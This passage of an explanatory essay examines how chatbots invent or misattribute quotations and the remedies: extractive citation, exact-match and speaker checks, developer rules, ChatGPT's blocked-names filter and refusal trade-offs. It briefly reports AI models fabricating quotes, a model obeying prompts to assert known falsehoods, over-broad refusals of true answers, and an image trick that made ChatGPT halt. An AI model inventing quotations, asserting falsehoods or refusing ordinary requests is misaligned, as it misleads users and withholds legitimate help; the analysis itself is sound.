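Sentence numbers are awkward when only part of a sentence is worth quoting. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* describes an alternative in which the model writes out the passage, perhaps with small errors, and software finds the closest match in the source. If the software then prints the source's version, a loose comparison is much safer than in *OpenNovelty*, because readers never see the model's errors. The software still needs a minimum similarity score, or it will return a match even for a quotation that the model made up.

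Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a developer feature, describes a commercial version. The software splits text files and PDFs into sentences. Claude refers to the sentences in a standard format, and the software turns each reference into the original text with its page number or character positions. Anthropic guarantees that every reference points to a real place in a supplied document.

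The guarantee does not cover the sentences Claude writes beside the references. *Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of the feature on text from one of Willison's own blog posts. Claude wrote that the GPT-4 barrier was "completely broken", and the software attached a passage in which Willison had written "this has changed completely". Claude's sentence was a reasonable summary, but only the text the software copied belongs in quotation marks. If an app had put Claude's sentence in quotation marks, it would have attributed Claude's words to Willison, next to a genuine link and passage.

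There is little public evidence on how well the feature works. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported that recall in internal tests was up to 15% better than with most systems developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines both faults, so it doesn't show how many quotations had been false.

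Choosing the right passage is harder than copying it. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractive system for more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. It calls the system "hallucination-free", which is fair if the term refers only to the wording of the extracts. To test the choice of passages, the researchers paired 20 search queries with five extracts each and marked the relevant text by hand. Only 47 of the 100 extracts contained relevant text.

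| Model | Share of relevant words it found | Share of returned words that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 45% | 65% |
| GLM-5 | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Small, told to select broadly | 73% | 34% |

The small model did best overall, largely because it often returned nothing when an extract was irrelevant. The test is small, and the researchers, who marked the text themselves, admit that judging relevance was difficult and subjective, but the pattern is plausible. One query was about how many training examples remained after a dataset had been cut down. Several models returned passages from an extract that described a dataset in detail but never mentioned cutting it down.

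A genuine but irrelevant quotation can make a person appear to answer a question nobody asked them. Dimensions in Testimony, which plays survivors' recorded answers, has the same weakness.

### The right words from the wrong person

Suppose the mayor publishes a newspaper column that includes these sentences:

> Engineers always ask for money. In 2019 Ruth Pell told us, "The dam will last ten years if you repair the spillway." I think it will last fifty without it.

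A resident asks a chatbot what the mayor thinks about the dam. The model selects Pell's sentence, characters 60 to 114 (counting from zero), and the software copies it. The chatbot then writes, "According to the mayor, 'The dam will last ten years if you repair the spillway.'" The quotation is exact, and the link opens the right column, which has the mayor's name at the top. But the answer credits the mayor with Pell's opinion, which the column rejects.

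A speaker check would first locate the copied words in the column. They are inside quotation marks there, so the program should not automatically attribute them to the column's author. It should look nearby for a name and a verb of speech, find "Ruth Pell told us", and compare that name with the one in the chatbot's answer. The names differ, so the program should correct the answer or withhold the quotation.

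Real articles are often less clear. A reporter may write "she said" several sentences after naming two women. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports that the best model identified the speaker correctly for 94.5% of quotations in novels, which leaves about one in 18 wrong. News articles may be easier because reporters usually name their sources, but a result from novels can't confirm that.

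Copying the whole sentence from the mayor's column would have included "Ruth Pell told us", so an attentive reader would have noticed the mistake. Developers can also make speakers easier to identify in transcripts by storing each person's turn as a separate passage that begins with the speaker's name. Anthropic recommends custom passages for transcripts, but the name has to be in the passage itself because Claude can't cite a document's title or background notes. AttriBench's results when models received the author's name give some reason to expect this to work.

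### Errors that remain

If a publisher blocks AI companies or a link no longer works, the system has no text to copy. An exact-match check would have rejected the quotations that Berlingske's AI tool made up when it didn't have the article, and an extractive system would have returned no quotations. Neither protection works if the software lets the model answer from memory and skips the check when a page is missing. The software should therefore not quote when it receives an error message or an empty page.

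**False quotations in the source.** An exact-match check would approve the fake Jeff Bezos quotation because the words appear on the websites that repeat it. GopherCite had a related problem because it treated any page Google returned as reliable. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On the TruthfulQA test, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotations it supplied, but only 22.2% both true and informative. A system can reduce this risk by looking for a transcript, a recording or the speaker's own publication, and by telling readers when it has found only a second-hand report.

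A check that allows ellipses can approve a quotation that reverses the speaker's meaning. If Pell had said "I would not call the dam safe", then "I would ... call the dam safe" would pass. Copying whole sentences prevents this, but a quotation can still mislead if the qualification is in the next sentence. A system could show the sentences on either side, or ask a model whether the surrounding text changes the meaning, though the model will sometimes be wrong, as in Verma's test.

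**Unsupported claims beside real quotations.** In the guideline test, GPT-5 mini did best at this, attaching exact quotations that fully supported 78.3% of its claims. Most of the remaining claims included details missing from the quotation, but some were stronger than their source. The researchers give the example of changing "should" to "must". Explicitly telling the models to support every point raised most of their scores but did not eliminate unsupported claims.

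A word-for-word search of a Hungarian speech won't find an English quotation from it, even if the translation is accurate. A program could store the Hungarian sentence and show it beside the English so that a bilingual reader can compare them. It could also search an official translation if there is one. Otherwise the English wording is the model's own, and the program should label it as a translation.

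Exact matching compares a quotation with the stored text, which may differ from what the person said. The speech recognition system Whisper, transcribing a story about an umbrella, added a killing that the speaker never mentioned. A chatbot could have quoted that transcript exactly and still attributed invented words to the speaker. Checking such a quotation requires the audio. Converting documents can cause similar problems. Recski and colleagues' software replaced some formulas with placeholders, and Anthropic's feature can't cite a scanned PDF that has no readable text.

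| Method | Invented or altered wording | Wrong speaker | Misleading cut | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source in the input | Less common | Less common | Still possible | Depends on finding and opening the page |
| Link added afterwards | Readers can find it | Readers can find it | Readers can find it | Readers' time |
| Training to quote | Less common | Still possible | Still possible | Training, and slightly weaker general skills |
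| Exact-match check | Caught | Missed | Missed | Rejects translations and tidied-up speech |
| Extractive quotation | Prevented in the copied text | Still possible | Less common with whole sentences | Stiffer answers and some irrelevant quotations |
| Speaker check | Missed | Mostly caught | Missed | Its own errors |

An exact-match check and a speaker check work well together, but they can't detect a false quotation in the source or an error in a transcript.

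### What readers give up

Answers made of quotations are easier to verify but harder to read. Worledge and colleagues compared several styles, from bare extracts to free prose, and their raters found the extracts least fluent and least useful. In another style, GPT-4 joined quotations with a few linking words, so that 82% of the words came from the sources. These answers read better, and people could check them quickly. When the researchers had GPT-4 reword the quotations, people took more than 40% longer to check a sentence.

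Quotations are a poor way to answer some questions. When the system that relied on quotations was asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, it produced four quotations showing that one was Argentine and the other British, but it didn't answer the question. A version that could summarise and draw conclusions began its answer with "No".

The study used GPT-4, and a current model might join quotations more smoothly. The loss of fluency matters less to someone who asks what Pell said about the dam, since they mainly want her words. A chatbot could also keep the copied quotations short and paraphrase the rest.

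The loss of coverage is harder to avoid. A system that quotes only from sources has to leave out every remark it can't retrieve, including real ones from local radio, paywalled interviews and books that nobody has digitised. A model may reproduce some of these remarks correctly without the source, but software then can't tell them from ones the model made up.

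## Does refusing to quote from memory work?

A model that never quotes from memory can't invent a quotation that way, but it also leaves out lines it could have quoted accurately. Refusing does the least harm as a fallback, when software has searched for the words and found no source. Nobody seems to have published a test of how reliably models would follow such a rule.

### Versions of the rule

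Suppose someone asks a chatbot that can't search the web what the engineer Ruth Pell said about a dam. The chatbot's answer depends on which rule its developer chose.

| Rule | The chatbot's answer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never quote without a source | It has no source for her words and suggests the council's minutes | The user gets no quotation, even if the model knew it |
| Quote only above a confidence level | It gives her sentence if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise declines | The model can be confident and wrong |
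| Paraphrase and say so | Pell urged the council to repair the spillway, but it doesn't have her exact words | Pell may not hold that opinion |
| Block the name | An error message | The user learns nothing about Pell or anyone who shares her name |

Paraphrasing is often the most useful option, because many people who ask for a quotation mainly want to know what the person thinks. It works best for a position someone has held for years. If a user asks what Emily Bender said about BlenderBot 3, "Bender criticised it" would still be false, even without quotation marks. The chatbot should describe her general views on language models and say that it knows of no comment from her on BlenderBot 3.

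The paraphrase also has to be recognizable as a paraphrase. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase of Scott Shambaugh for Shambaugh's own words. That mistake would have been harder to make if the sentence had begun "Shambaugh argues that".

A confidence level requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports two independent signals inside Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. One separated right from wrong answers among the questions the model attempted, and the other tracked whether it declined to answer. A developer could therefore set a threshold on the first signal without relying on the model's decisions to decline. In Qwen3, the apparent error signal seemed to be mostly the refusal signal. These were factual questions, though, and Naboulsi's detector of false statements failed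 on citations, so the signal may not work for quotations.

### What developers tell their models

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to deal with quoting from memory only indirectly, through guidance on uncertainty and copyright.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks "no answer" below a correct answer but above a "hedged wrong answer" (OpenAI, 2025). By that ranking, introducing a false quotation with "I think" is worse than declining to quote.

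One of the Spec's examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program calculates from a text, but it also fits quotations well. A single wrong character makes a hash useless. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model may recite it. For "gremlin", the model should recommend a tool that calculates the hash, and a wrong guess counts as a violation even if the model admits it is unsure. By the same approach, a model would recite the most widely copied quotations and look up the rest.

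The Spec also tells models to round numbers they are unsure of, for instance by writing that "over 100" large species died out in the last ice age instead of 127. Similarly, a model can paraphrase a quotation when it is unsure of the exact wording.

The Spec gives this advice on uncertainty its lowest rank, below users' instructions, so a user who insists on a best guess may be entitled to one. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A request for a remark that nobody made contains such a premise.

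The Spec's own examples are not always strict about sources. In one, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model answer quotes an antisemitic sentence and attributes it to a 1930s leaflet, but gives no title, author or archive that would let a reader find it.

Anthropic publishes much of Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, bars Claude from reproducing "song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles", even in part, but exempts lyrics and poems first published before 1929. The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), has no such ban in its section on refusals.

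This is evidently a copyright rule, and a poor substitute for a rule about accuracy. It bars passages from *1984*, a book that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost completely, but allows an obscure poem from 1890 that a model could easily misquote. Read literally, it might also stop Claude from repeating a politician's sentence from a news article, though not from inventing one.

Both prompts also tell Claude to avoid "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". That covers a made-up endorsement, but not a misquotation in a factual answer or a quotation attributed to someone who isn't a public figure, such as a local engineer. The September prompt comes closest to a general rule when it tells Claude to say so if it can't verify a fact, and to admit ignorance if it has no real basis for one. Claude could still give a doubtful quotation with a caveat, which people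 can easily leave out when they copy the quotation.

Claude may have other rules that are not in the published prompt. The programmer Simon Willison received a response from Claude stating that its full instructions also include web search and citation guidelines, and he complains that crucial portions remain unpublished.

### Do models follow such rules?

Models follow most of their developers' rules in easy cases. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

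These figures are only weak evidence about quotations. Guo and Wolfe used fewer than three prompts for each point and report no separate result for quoting. Their prompts were simple everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. The company that builds an app usually writes its system prompt, so a careless or dishonest company could weaken a rule against inventing quotations.

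Users can also keep asking after a refusal. Under Claude's September prompt, the model is supposed to keep declining narrower or reworded requests for copyrighted text for the rest of the conversation. No published test appears to measure whether it does, or whether any model keeps refusing to quote a person. Even if a model declined 95% of the time, a user who asked five times would get at least one quotation in 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of conversations, assuming each attempt were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since an earlier refusal might make the next one more likely, or repeated requests might make it less likely.

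An exact-match check would be more dependable than an instruction not to quote from memory, because it would work even if the user kept asking. However, it would miss invented speech printed without quotation marks.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the chat when they asked about "David Mayer". They soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

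At least two of these men had complained about false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article.

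Ars Technica inferred from this that OpenAI had blocked names after complaints, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. That explanation is probably right for Hood, but OpenAI didn't explain the list. Turley said he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, but his name worked normally.

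Other people on the list may have had privacy concerns. Mind Matters notes that Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority and that Zittrain had often spoken about the "right to be forgotten", but it only speculates that they had asked for restrictions. OpenAI called the block on "David Mayer" a mistake by one of its tools and lifted it within days.

ChatGPT's block on names such as David Mayer was a fixed filter on its output, separate from the model. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer* reports that even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the error. A filter like this stops every false quotation or accusation that names the person, and clever prompting can't turn it off because the model doesn't control it.

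Blocking names leaves several gaps. The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's API, so other companies' apps could still produce the names. A chatbot could also attribute an invented remark to "the mayor" without naming him. And a block that depends on complaints doesn't help people who don't know a chatbot has misquoted them, or stop chatbots from quoting invented witnesses.

The filter also blocks true answers. Someone who had heard that Hood went to prison could not find out from ChatGPT whether it was true. Zittrain had just written an article about AI regulation for The Atlantic, but ChatGPT could not name its author. Other people called David Mayer could not use their own name with ChatGPT, and Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have got its help sorting a class list.

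Blocked names also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who worked at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

A better filter would withhold only quotations attributed to the person. If the problem is one known false sentence, a narrower filter could block just that sentence and close variants. Neither filter would protect the person from a false paraphrase, but both would still let the chatbot correct the record.

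### A thousand requests

A made-up example shows what different policies trade away. Suppose users ask a chatbot for 1,000 quotations and it can't search the web.

- 250 requests are for famous lines, and the model would get 240 exactly right.
- 400 are for lesser-known remarks that people really made, and it would get 60 right.
- 350 are for remarks that nobody made, so it would get none right.

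Suppose a model would produce 300 accurate quotations and 700 false ones if it answered every request, and that a confidence threshold lets through 80% of the accurate quotations and 5% of the false ones.

| Policy | False quotations issued | Accurate quotations issued | Accurate quotations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Answer above the threshold | 35 | 240 | 60 |

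Answering everything produces 60 more accurate quotations than using the threshold, but also 665 more false ones, so it is worse for almost any purpose. Refusing everything is better than using the threshold only if one false quotation does more harm than about seven accurate ones do good. That seems likely for a survivor's testimony or an engineer's supposed confession, but not for a line from *Hamlet*.

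The threshold's results depend heavily on what people ask for. If the users were news writers seeking comments on last week's events, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 quotations would be accurate. The same threshold would then let through 40 accurate quotations and about 48 false ones, so most of the quotations readers saw would be false. The threshold also works less well if the model's confidence mostly reflects how familiar the speaker's name is. If it let through 20% of the false quotations in the original example, readers would see 140 of them.

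Real systems show the same trade-off. *REMem* (2026) tested tools that help AI systems remember past events, using questions about long conversations, including some questions that the record couldn't answer. One tool, Graphiti, declined 954 times, and only 38.9% of those refusals were correct. The paper's own system, REMem, declined 344 times, and 73.3% of those refusals were correct. Calculations from these rates suggest that Graphiti declined about 580 questions that had answers and failed to decline about 70 that didn't. REMem declined about 90 questions that had answers but failed to decline about 190 that didn't. If the questions asked for quotations, a model could invent one each time it failed to decline, so the system with the better overall score isn't necessarily the safer one.

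### What refusal costs

Refusing to quote from memory is most obviously a loss for famous lines and old texts. A student who wants the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* gains nothing from a refusal, because many models can recite it correctly and a small error couldn't harm any living person.

But the texts that models recall best are mostly the ones copied all over the web, which are easy to find by searching. A chatbot that can search therefore loses little by refusing to quote from memory. Refusing is mainly a drawback for models without search, and for them a high threshold for quoting famous texts from memory makes sense.

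Authors can also lose credit if a cautious chatbot uses their ideas without quoting or naming them. AttriBench found that models already omit some groups of authors more often than others, and a threshold for quoting that favours famous names could widen the gap. The chatbot should judge the wording and the speaker separately. If it knows whose idea it is but not the exact sentence, it can paraphrase and name the author.

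Sometimes the wording of a quotation is known but it is unclear who said it, as with the line about insanity that people credit to Einstein. A chatbot can quote such a line without naming a speaker, even if the user prefers a particular one. The grading instructions in *MemSyco-Bench* treat such a preference as "context, not evidence".

Refusing to quote from memory does the most harm to accounts of atrocities. Without testimony, a chatbot's answer about a massacre may contain only dates, death tolls and the perpetrators' orders, reducing the victims to a number. OpenAI's Model Spec describes refusing polarising topics as "itself a form of agenda". Declining to supply a witness's exact words is a much narrower refusal, because the chatbot can still describe what happened and direct the reader to a real collection, such as David Boder's interviews from 1946.

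For a little-known massacre, the model may have no testimony at all, and it should then say so.

### When to refuse and when to search

When the original words are available, quoting from a source is better than refusing. In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose search finds a reliable source for 450 of the 650 real remarks and software copies the words from it. The chatbot then supplies 450 accurate quotations, more than the 300 it could have produced from memory. It declines the other 550 requests, 350 of which were for remarks that nobody made.

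The chatbot should combine the two safeguards by searching first, copying the words if it finds them, and otherwise paraphrasing or declining. A refusal should also be specific. "I found no record of Pell commenting on this" is more useful than "I can't help with that", provided the chatbot did search.

Refusing is better than quoting when the source is doubtful, like the websites that repeat the fake Jeff Bezos quotation. It is also better when the source is an automatic transcript with no surviving audio and the quotation would damage someone, or when the chatbot can't trace testimony to an archive or a published account.

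Source links and correct refusals matter most for private conversations, because nobody else has a copy. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people remember what was said in their own homes. Its users can't check a doubtful answer elsewhere, and the assistant is meant to make up for gaps in their own memory. REMORA therefore stores a pointer to the source with every record, and its tests measure whether both answers and refusals are correct. Few chatbot tests measure both for quotations, so a developer could make a model refuse far too often, or far too rarely, without noticing.
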